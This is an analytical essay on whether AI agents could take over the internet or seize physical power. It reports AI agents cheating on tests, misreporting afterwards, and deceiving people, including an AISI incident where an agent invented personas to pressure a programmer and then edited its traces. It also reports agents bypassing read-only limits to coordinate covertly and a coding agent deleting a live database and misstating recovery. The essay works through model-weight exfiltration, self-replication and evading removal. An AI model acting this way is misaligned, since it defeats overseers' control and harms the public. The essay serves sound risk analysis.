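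OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. These large differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

Even a low rate can matter when many agents work at once. If 10,000 agents faced situations like these and cheated 0.8% of the time, there would be about 80 cases of cheating. If the agents could see one another's work, as in Vaid's experiments, each case might lead to more. Most would probably be minor, but Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that minor cheating may signal worse behaviour when the stakes are higher.

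A low score on one test does not guarantee good behaviour on another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of Gray Swan's best performer, GPT-6.2 Astra, carried out forbidden attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI had turned off the filters that block hacking, but no real system was at risk because it simulated the whole environment. GPT-6.2 Astra may be better behaved, or Gray Swan's everyday tasks may not prompt models to misbehave as a hacking test does.

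Asking the agents what they did is not a reliable check. In an earlier set of hacking tests, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI examined tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not consistently admit what they had tried, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

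## Could AI agents take over the internet?

AI agents could probably knock out major internet services for hours or days, and they might be able to keep control of millions of hijacked machines for months. They are very unlikely to gain lasting control of most of the world's connected machines by the end of 2027, because they would have to break into billions of different devices and keep their own models running while people tried to stop them.

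### What Amodei predicted

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) contains the best-known forecast of a takeover. Amodei wrote on 12 September that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents about as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face in July, but more capable, might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". That period, March to September 2027, has not started yet.

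Amodei said he was worried about what agents could do, but he did not say they would do it. If September 2027 passes without a takeover, he may still have been right about their abilities. He expected those abilities to grow fast because AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI since about the summer.

Press reports differ on the details. The essay puts the potential damage at "hundreds of billions of dollars" and says it would keep growing if AI became more powerful without safeguards. Ortutay reported only "billions". Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, quoted the figure correctly but opened by saying the takeover could happen within half a year, which is only the start of the period given in the essay.

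No past cyberattack has cost nearly as much. Even $200 billion would be about 20 times the White House's estimate for NotPetya. Surnow's *Who Pays?* lists costs for a data breach at the credit company Equifax that add up to about $1.8 billion.

Yet Amodei's damage figure is small for the event he described. The world economy produces roughly $300 billion in goods and services a day, and permanently losing control of the entire internet would surely cost more than a day's output. The figure better fits a severe but temporary disruption.

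### Three meanings of "take over"

Several security professionals were sceptical when Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, asked them about the forecast. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, said it would be more useful to ask "what 'take over' means operationally". It could mean at least three things:

| Meaning | Machines involved | Duration | Hardest part |
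|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting major services | Possibly under 1% of machines, if many services depend on them | Hours or days | Getting into a widely used supplier |
| Running a persistent botnet | Millions | Months, despite efforts to remove it | Keeping the controlling AI running |
| Controlling most machines | More than 10 billion | Indefinitely | Breaking into very different systems and keeping them all |

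The last row assumes about 20 billion connected devices, in line with industry estimates for 2025. The four botnets that police disrupted in March 2026 had hijacked just over three million devices in total. Controlling most connected devices would mean hijacking more than 3,000 times as many.

Ciaran Martin, the former NCSC head, said the forecast was "not a credible warning". Johnson reported his objection that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break in, how its botnet would survive on the internet, or how it would escape law enforcement. Greg Notch, chief technology officer at the security company Expel, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and told Sabin that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how they would happen.

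Martin is right that a forecast with dates and a damage figure should include a mechanism. When it doesn't, the best way to judge the forecast is to work out what a swarm of AI agents would need for each kind of takeover.

### Breaking in widely

Dhamani thinks taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible, even for AI agents, because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. A flaw in one company's cameras does not help an intruder get into another company's phones. A worm that relies on a single flaw stops spreading when there are no more machines with that flaw to infect.

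Variety among machines gives less protection against agents, which can look for a different way into each one. They may not need new flaws to get in. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

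But breaking into networks one at a time is expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on AISI's hardened test network had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. At that rate, a million attempts would cost $168 million, and completing them in 30 days would take about 21,000 agents working at once. That number is realistic, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands in July. Attacking 100 million networks would cost nearly $17 billion. Many real targets are easier to break into than AISI's network, but others have people watching for intruders.

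A swarm could get much further by attacking suppliers. Rahul Madduluri, chief technology officer at the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents could cause damage worldwide by breaking into just a few popular software suppliers. CrowdStrike's faulty update disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world by crashing less than 1% of Windows computers.

A recent case makes this route more plausible. Researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat and spread to a victim's contacts without anyone clicking anything. People directed the work, but it showed how one flaw in a popular product can expose a huge number of users, even when their devices and networks differ.

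In May 2026 someone uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a library of code that programmers build into their own software. Franzen reported that researchers had linked the uploads to OpenAI agents. RubyGems had not confirmed this by mid-September, according to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article about Amodei's forecast. If the researchers are right, agents have already attacked the kind of supplier Madduluri had in mind, though without causing global damage.

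The internet's variety is a good reason to doubt that agents could control all of it, but it is much weaker evidence against their disrupting a great deal of it at once.

### Staying in and working together

Amodei's botnet would also have to be persistent. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but an AI-run botnet might find another way in after each repair.

A company as large as Google may be able to strengthen its defences quickly, but Ortutay notes that smaller companies, schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to update their software and build defences.

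But a swarm would have to choose between causing damage and staying hidden. Volt Typhoon stayed in some American networks for at least five years by doing little that anyone would notice. Governments, software companies and network operators would immediately try to remove a botnet that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It could keep some machines for a long time, but probably not the ones whose owners were losing the most money.

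Coordination is less of an obstacle than it once seemed. Franzen reported that OpenAI's agents had used a largely abandoned German programmers' wiki as a message board before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them, but they left about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, trading answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers later found at least ten other websites that OpenAI agents had used in a similar way.

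Investigators can read a public message board and try to have it taken down, so a swarm that relied on one could lose it quickly. But the agents had moved between sites, so deleting a single board would not have stopped all of them from communicating.

The agents wouldn't have to make very good decisions either. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. His argument is more convincing for disruption than for lasting control, because a mistake can reveal a hidden botnet but matters little to an attacker who only wants to cause damage.

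### Could a model escape from its data centre?

Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 over the danger of superintelligence. His resignation post had 170 million views within about nine days, according to the Chinese magazine article *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师* (笛苇, 2026). Coxon told CBS News that people could not "unplug" the most advanced models once companies had deployed them, because the models would copy themselves to thousands of other computers.

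Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that there was "a zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models doing this. In a post that Johnson quoted, Tait said the models run on what are in effect supercomputers, almost all of which are in data centres. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made the same objection to Ortutay, adding that very little of the world's computing equipment could host such systems.

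Some arithmetic shows how large the problem is. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but suppose one has a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and each takes up one byte:

1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes

A home router might have 256 megabytes of memory. Holding the model would take all the memory of about 3,900 such routers, leaving none for their normal functions.

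Mirai's 600,000 devices would have had enough memory for about 150 copies if every device were a router like this, but the copies would be too slow and unreliable to be much use. If data had to pass through all 3,900 routers to produce each word, and each step took 20 milliseconds, one word would take 78 seconds and a 500-word plan about 11 hours. Even if each router worked 99.9% of the time, all 3,900 would be working at once only about 2% of the time. Spare routers would help, but they would make the system even larger.

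A powerful AI server is much better suited to running the model. One with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory, just enough to hold it. A model this size would therefore need one very expensive machine rather than a whole data centre, although running thousands of agents would take many more machines.

Tait's objection is strong against the idea that a top model could run on computers in ordinary homes and offices, but it doesn't rule out a model moving from one data centre to another. Coxon's claim would be more plausible if the thousands of computers were AI servers, but the owners of most AI servers pay large electricity bills and would probably notice someone else using the machines.

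The model would first have to copy its own files to outside computers. Sending 1,000 gigabytes takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. A developer that strictly limits outgoing traffic from the computers that store its models therefore has a good chance of noticing the theft before it finishes. This obstacle doesn't apply to open-weight models because their files are already public.

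### Hijacked devices only need to obey

AI agents could run on a relatively small number of powerful servers and control a botnet of millions of cameras and routers, so the devices would not need to run the AI themselves. The agents could send them simple commands, such as to flood a website with traffic. The devices would supply the traffic and hide where the attack came from, while their owners paid for the electricity and internet connections.

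This answers part of the hardware objection. A trillion-parameter model cannot work well on home routers, but it may be able to control millions of them from servers elsewhere. It would still depend on those servers, and defenders would have far fewer of them to find than cameras and routers.

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that this dependence gives defenders an advantage they never had against older botnets. Hijacking an ordinary device costs an attacker almost nothing once the malicious software is working, but agents need models and computing power for as long as they run. The owner of a commercial model can watch the agents and cut them off, and an attacker who uses an open-weight model still has to pay for computing.

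Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, thinks an AI could escape from its developer. He told Ortutay that it could contact a cloud computing company and find a way to run on hardware that the developer does not control. It might pay for the service, or someone else might pay without knowing the AI was there. It could then spread by hacking more hardware or getting money such as Bitcoin.

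Money may not be much of an obstacle for an AI that can steal. Surnow notes that North Korean hackers took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. That would pay for nearly nine million attempts at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's test runs. But a state backed those hackers and could protect them, and an AI would have to turn stolen money into computing power without the cloud company or the police noticing.

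The ability to restrain agents also helps only if someone is ready to use it, and in July OpenAI took days to notice what its agents were doing.

Developers have less control over open-weight models because they cannot withdraw them. Sabin reported that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has described several cases in which attackers switched to open models after Claude's safeguards hindered them. If AISI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones still holds, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra might appear between about April and July 2027, within the period Amodei named.

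Instead of copying its own model, an agent could pass its notes and goals to agents running on an open-weight model, much as OpenAI's agents passed their work to others before their runs ended. The new agents might be less capable, but the original model's developer could not shut them down by cutting off access to that model.

### What self-replication tests have found

Thickstun told Ortutay that fears of a takeover would feel more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Some tests offer limited evidence that models can do this.

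In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves when told to. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. The conditions were easy because the agents had access to their own files and made the copies on the same computer.

AISI's RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, covered more of the abilities a runaway model would need. They separately measured how well models could obtain money and computing power, steal model files, install a copy elsewhere and keep it running. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. It did this well on the hardest versions of nine groups. The models had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies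 running. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

In December 2025, AISI reported that success rates in its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests were simplified and took place in controlled conditions. AI models have become much better at hacking since then, so the figures probably understate what the best models can do now.

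Smaller models are less capable but could run in many more places. Anthropic researchers have warned that small models might soon form self-replicating worms on insecure household devices, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could Soon Spread on Their Own* (2026). The researchers also said that current systems were unreliable. Such a worm would carry its own model, so it would not depend on a central server that police could seize, but it would probably be much worse than a larger model at getting past good defences.

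### Surviving efforts to shut it down

A high score on a replication test does not show that copies would spread, because defenders can remove them. In a simple model, the result depends on three things:

new copies made by each copy = attempts per day × chance of success × days before removal

If the answer is above one, the number of copies grows. If it is below one, they eventually die out. The following figures are invented and assume one attempt a day:

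| Chance of success | Days before removal | New copies per copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 0.2 | Dies out |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | Grows |
| 20% | 3 | 0.6 | Dies out |

If each copy of an AI agent made two more, a single copy would have more than 1,000 descendants in the tenth generation. Removing copies in three days instead of ten would make their number shrink, even if break-ins stayed just as easy.

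Real copies would have different chances of success. The first might find poorly protected servers, while later ones would face defenders who knew what to look for. The number of powerful AI servers is also limited. But agents might learn from failed attempts and share what worked.

Borders could slow the defenders down. Thickstun said things could get "really out of hand" if people shut a model down in one place and it then appeared in Russia, where they could not reach it. He considered this completely unrealistic with today's large models. Even the March 2026 operation against four ordinary botnets needed three countries to cooperate. A government that wanted to use a runaway swarm against its rivals might refuse to help.

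Defenders would still have drastic options. Cloud companies could switch off suspicious AI servers, internet providers could block the botnet's traffic, and organisations could disconnect important machines. These measures would also disrupt services, so defenders might hesitate to use them early. Defenders also rely on the internet to share warnings and send out software updates, so an attack that disrupted it could slow their response.

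### Which kinds of takeover are plausible

Agents could probably already disrupt major services. One successful attack on a supplier that many services share might be enough, and the agents would not need to stay hidden or keep running for long. Faults and human attackers have both caused disruptions costing billions of dollars, so agents could plausibly cause one too. A disruption costing hundreds of billions would be much harder to cause, because the attack would have to hit several suppliers or prevent people from repairing their systems quickly.

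A persistent botnet is plausible during the period Amodei named, especially if people help run it. Someone could rent servers for the agents, replace those that police seized, and choose a country where arrest was unlikely. The botnet would then count mainly as a danger from hackers or governments. A swarm without human help would have to do all of this itself, and no public test has shown an AI system sustaining such an operation for months against active defenders.

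Agents acting on their own might also have little reason to wreck the internet. A more capable swarm that was only trying to pass a test, like the agents in July, might quietly take over machines, and a widespread outage could cut it off from them. The kind of botnet that agents are most likely to build without being told to may therefore do much less damage than Amodei fears, at least at first.

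Control of the entire internet is the least supported part of his forecast. The variety of networks, which Dhamani points out, is a serious obstacle to taking over billions of devices, and the need for powerful servers would make it hard to keep them. Even access to a few major suppliers would not give a swarm lasting control, because those companies could rebuild their systems and their customers could disconnect.

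But the hardware objection could weaken quickly. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte per parameter, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming PC. If a model that small could hack as well as GPT-6.2 Astra, an AI swarm could run on millions of PCs, and defenders could no longer rely on finding a limited number of powerful servers.

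## Could control of networks give an AI physical power over people?

An AI system that broke into industrial networks could cause blackouts, water shortages and deaths. In tests, AI agents have already pushed simulated machinery into harmful states. But using such attacks to gain lasting power over humanity would take much more than hacking.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the SentinelOne researcher who called the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence, thinks people who predict catastrophe skip this gap. He told Johnson that they rely on "magical thinking" that AI will be able to hack everything, so it can control everything, so it will kill everyone. Carlsmith and other serious proponents make a more careful argument. But the chain is worth testing because each claim could be false even if the one before it were true.

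### Hacking everything

No AI system can hack everything today. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's "Elite" challenges on real products. *AI Security Risks* (Brenner, 2026) reports Ciaran Martin's objection that takeover scenarios assume the failure of three decades of defences, including separated networks, monitoring and teams that respond to break-ins.

Martin wrote that in September, before GPT-6.2 Astra got through many such defences on AISI's hardest test network. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), though no security team was watching. A few badly protected plants may also be enough for an attacker who wants to cause physical harm, so the danger depends more on whether hacking a company gives control of its machinery.

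### From the office to the plant

A water company's office network carries email, bills and staff records. Its pumps and valves run on operational technology, the computers that control physical processes in industries such as power, water and manufacturing. In a well-designed plant, only a few closely monitored connections link the two, so an intruder who can read office email still can't start a pump.

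In January 2026 an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that within hours Claude found a server linking the offices to the plant, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude picked out the server as an important target and tried to guess its password, but failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the plant. It concluded that AI had made industrial equipment easier for an intruder to notice, but had not added any new way of attacking it.

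An intruder who gets into a plant's network still has to understand how the plant works. Industrial controllers are small computers that read sensors and operate pumps, valves and motors. They come from many manufacturers, and engineers program them differently at each site, so a number that sets the temperature at one plant may do nothing at another. That is partly why Stuxnet's developers had to build it for one particular plant.

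Some safety devices have no computer to hack. On a boiler, a spring holds the relief valve shut until the steam pressure passes a set limit, and no command sent over a network can keep it closed after that. Many plants also have separate safety computers, which are more vulnerable. In 2017 intruders reached the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, though their tampering shut the plant down rather than causing an explosion.

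Attacks in Poland in December 2025 show how much these barriers can achieve. Attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity response team. The grid company lost remote control of the farms, but they kept generating electricity. Security software blocked an attack on a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers.

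The attackers got further at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says the attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The operators responded quickly, and nobody lost heating. Poland had freezing weather and snowstorms at the time, so a long heating failure could have killed people.

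### What weakens the barriers

Companies connect plants to outside networks so that engineers can manage them remotely. The attackers reached the smaller Polish plant through a badly configured private mobile network, and CERT Polska found that many other Polish organisations had made the same mistake.

In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 internet-connected controllers at American water systems, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency urged utilities to take down exposed systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*).

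Differences between sites give less protection when many plants buy the same controllers or use the same maintenance company. Owners also keep industrial equipment for decades, and many old controllers execute commands without checking who sent them.

AI may make it easier to adapt an attack from one controller to another. Cybersecurity Dive reports that researchers at the security company Forescout had Claude adapt a known attack to a similar controller from the same manufacturer. The work took eight hours, and the researchers had to steer Claude away from several dead ends. Claude then disabled the controller by accident while trying to improve the attack.

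An attacker can sometimes stop an industrial operation without reaching its control systems. In May 2021 ransomware hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and petrol stations ran out of fuel.

An AI system that already runs a plant doesn't have to break in to control it. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes AI agents that monitored a simulated industrial process, formed hypotheses about it and adjusted its settings themselves. This was only a proof of concept, but if companies put such agents in charge of real plants, fewer experienced operators might be left to step in when something went wrong.

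Vehicles are already vulnerable to attacks over networks. In 2015 two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over a mobile network, and its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Robots are less of a worry for now. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, but most are arms fixed to factory floors. A hijacked arm could kill a worker beside it but could not leave the building. Robots that can move around and repair things would be a much greater worry, because they could do the physical work that an AI system now needs people to do.

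### Tests on simulated plants

In summer 2025, the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used Claude to recreate a known attack on a simulated water treatment plant, to test whether new defences would stop it. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) says recreating the attack, which had more than 100 steps, took three hours instead of weeks. People guided Claude and had prepared some of its tools. When one of those tools failed, Claude switched to another known method, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, was far weaker than today's best models.

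AISI tests whether models can attack a simulated industrial network, called Cooling Tower, without help. Claude Mythos Preview failed in April 2026, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The failure therefore revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model soon succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI had given the model a foothold in the network, and nobody was defending the network.

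*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on real industrial controllers connected to simulated processes, such as heating a liquid or keeping water tanks at the right level. The agents had network access to a controller and a harmful goal, such as overheating the liquid, but no technical details of how the controller worked. An agent succeeded if it kept the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds. Five models made 48 attempts each.

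| Stage reached | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a value linked to the process | 137 |
| Kept the process abnormal for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept it in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Most failures happened at two points. In 98 runs the agent never read the controller's data, and in 62 it changed a relevant value but could not keep the process in the harmful state against the controller's corrections. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once with every combination of controller and process.

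These results weaken the argument that unfamiliar equipment will protect plants. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such equipment slows agents down but is not a lasting barrier, because agents can learn what they need by experimenting. Agents also did better when they could see more measurements of the process. In a set of matched runs, those that had changed a relevant value succeeded 64% of the time with the extra measurements, compared with 44% without them.

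But the controllers in the laboratory accepted changes that a well-protected plant might reject. No operators were there to intervene, and the experiment did not test whether an agent could damage equipment. Overfilling a simulated tank is also far less serious than causing a disaster. None of these tests covered a whole attack, from an office computer to physical damage, while staff tried to stop it.

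### Which systems could harm the most people?

Hackers have caused so few physical disasters that accidents and bad weather are often a better guide to the possible harm. The table gives rough judgements for a serious attack on each system.

| System | Likely scale of harm | Time to recover | Dependence on other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Millions of people without electricity, with deaths rising if the cut lasts for days | Hours or days, but possibly a year or more if large equipment is destroyed | Needs fuel and communications, and almost everything else needs power |
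| Water | Usually one town or city, with many people ill if contamination goes unnoticed | Hours or days by hand, longer after contamination | Needs electricity and treatment chemicals |
| Hospitals | Patients at one hospital or in one region | Often weeks | Need power, water, staff and outside suppliers |
| Connected vehicles | From one crash to hundreds of deaths if one make fails at once | Hours to clear roads, weeks to fix the software | Need mobile networks for updates, and roads with working signals |

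Power cuts could probably do the most harm, and their length matters more than the number of people affected. In April 2025 a blackout hit almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, but most customers had electricity again by the next morning and few people died. In February 2021 millions of Texans lost power during a winter storm, many for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, most from cold. To kill large numbers of people, an attacker would therefore have to prevent repairs as well as switch off the supply.

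Longer power cuts also disrupt other systems. Water pumps stop, phone masts run out of battery power and hospitals need fuel for their generators. When part of San Francisco lost electricity in December 2025, driverless Waymo taxis stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets, although nobody had hacked them.

Water systems are harder to disrupt all at once because there are so many of them. The United States has 152,000 public ones, and they often lack defences, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. The summer attacks reached at least 12 states without causing widespread disruption, ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported. Some operators briefly suspended water service or dealt with sewage floods, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Contamination could be much worse. In 1993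 a parasite got through a Milwaukee treatment plant and made about 400,000 people ill.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a malicious update reaches a million cars, 5% of them are moving when it takes effect, and one in 100 of those has a crash that kills someone. The resulting 500 deaths would be a disaster, but about as many people die on American roads every five days.

### Acting through people

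An AI system might not need to hack machinery if it could get people to act for it by paying, persuading or deceiving them. A technician with a key and a password can bypass the barriers between an office network and a plant.

AI systems have already tried to use people in this way. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight, to get help with a puzzle designed to keep out bots. A researcher operated the website for it.

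In July 2026, agents did something similar during AISI tests that gave them internet access, though they had not been instructed to deceive anyone. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a real programmer to approve malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

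The programmer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only on an isolated system, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI could not tell when the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. It warned that, in several cases, only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding.

Some people will commit sabotage for a recruiter they have never met. In March 2024 a group of men burned down a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine. Their ringleader had taken instructions from Russia's Wagner Group over the messaging app Telegram. An AI system with money could recruit people the same way, and some of them might think they were doing ordinary work.

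The London case also suggests that recruiting people has limits, because police arrested the ringleader within weeks. Recruiting many people would increase the risk of discovery. If an AI system approached a million people and one in 1,000 agreed to help, it would have 1,000 helpers and 999,000 people who could report it. It could reduce that risk by choosing people carefully or by deceiving them about what they were doing. But to hold territory or run an economy, it would need huge numbers of people to keep cooperating, and many of them would eventually realize they were working for an AI.

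### From regional disaster to permanent loss of control

AI could plausibly contribute to a regional disaster that killed hundreds or thousands of people, especially by cutting off power in extreme weather. Those people's government would still exist, and engineers from elsewhere could help to rebuild. For humanity to lose control permanently, an AI system acting against people's wishes would also have to:

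- disable or take over essential systems in many countries at once, and defeat repairs for months;
- keep its own data centres supplied with electricity, cooling and spare parts;
- stop armies and governments from destroying those data centres or cutting off their power;
- get enough people or robots to keep working for it indefinitely.

Some of these aims conflict, because an AI system that wrecked the power grid would soon leave its own computers without power. It could instead threaten to cause a blackout unless governments left it alone, but they would then know it existed and have a strong reason to find it.

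Killing everyone would be harder still. Hundreds of millions of people have no electricity at home, and many more drink from wells or springs. They would suffer if trade and food supplies collapsed, but hacking power stations and waterworks could not kill them all directly. An AI system would need another weapon, such as an engineered disease, which would require laboratories and people or robots to work in them.

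The barriers would be much weaker if people had already given an AI system control of most factories, power stations and armed drones, because it would not need to hack them.

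## Are people who use AI, or badly built systems, the greater danger?

Badly built systems and people who use AI have so far done much more harm than AI acting on its own. Both dangers will probably grow as AI improves. They are also hard to separate from loss of control, because a ruler who replaces soldiers with AI, or a company that rushes out a barely tested system, may be unable to stop it later.

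### Rulers who no longer need helpers

Dictators cannot watch or arrest a whole population alone. They need officials to keep files, analysts to read them, and police and soldiers to act on them, and any of these people may refuse. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces did not fire. In August 1991 elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed within days.

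In January 2026 Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could remove this check. People who carry out a dictator's orders often limit how cruel they will be, but AI systems might not. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He worries more about such seizures of power than about misuse by individuals and small groups. His list of possible culprits starts with China's government, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own.

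*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that person. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass every security test and later help stage a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for hacking, planning and weapons design to themselves until nobody could resist them.

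Soldiers who refuse orders often fail to stop rulers from using force. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused to lead his troops against protesters, but other officers took over and the army opened fire. And rulers with AI armies would still depend on workers to keep the machines running.

Amodei also considers the objection that nuclear weapons might deter a country from conquering others with drones. He thinks AI might find hidden submarines, or that a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never give its targets a clear moment to retaliate. To the objection that other countries might develop defences, he replies that they would need equally powerful AI, and that a balance between rival powers would not help the people living under each of them.

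### Surveillance with a small staff

Analysts are probably easier to replace than soldiers. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people, or one for every 180. For a government to check each of 25 million phone lines for ten minutes a month would take about 26,000 analysts working 160 hours a month. If AI did the first check and passed on one line in 10,000 for an hour's review, 16 analysts would be enough.

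A real system in Mali covers about that many lines. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The consultant built it for Mali's intelligence service. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and produce a file on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the check for a court order removed. Anthropic did not connect any particular arrest to the platform, though the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented abductions of opposition figures by Mali's security services.

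Anthropic also describes a Chinese religious affairs unit that once employed many teams of analysts. A single office now does the work, using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Iran, a security unit used Claude to build a browser add-on, disguised as a guide to prayer times, that collected people's identities from social networks. Russian hackers stole access to live streams from victims' cameras.

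The best evidence that such systems lead to mass detention is older. In Xinjiang, in western China, police fed data from cameras, checkpoints and phones into a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. According to leaked official documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called "education and training". The software could pick suspects, but the authorities still needed police and guards to detain them.

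An AI system could itself act as a check by refusing to help. Claude refused some requests, including several for covert interrogation. But after it declined to write a report on suppressing unrest, a Chinese user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Refusals also help only while the government depends on a model that refuses. The Malian platform runs on local models, so the surveillance continued after Anthropic banned the consultant.

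Anthropic sees only how people use its own products, and it chose its most notable cases, so nobody can use them to estimate how common AI surveillance is.

### "Artificial stupidity"

Badly designed technology can hurt people without anyone wanting it to. In 2015 Sanjay Sarma, an MIT engineer who helped develop the Internet of Things, said that "artificial stupidity" worried him more than superior intelligence. On this view, a system that controls something important can be dangerous without outwitting people if it makes a mistake when nobody is ready to correct it.

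An AI system with more access than it needs can do more damage when it makes a mistake. In July 2025 an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer, Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data. A coding agent needs a copy of a database to test its code on, but it rarely needs permission to delete the live one. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

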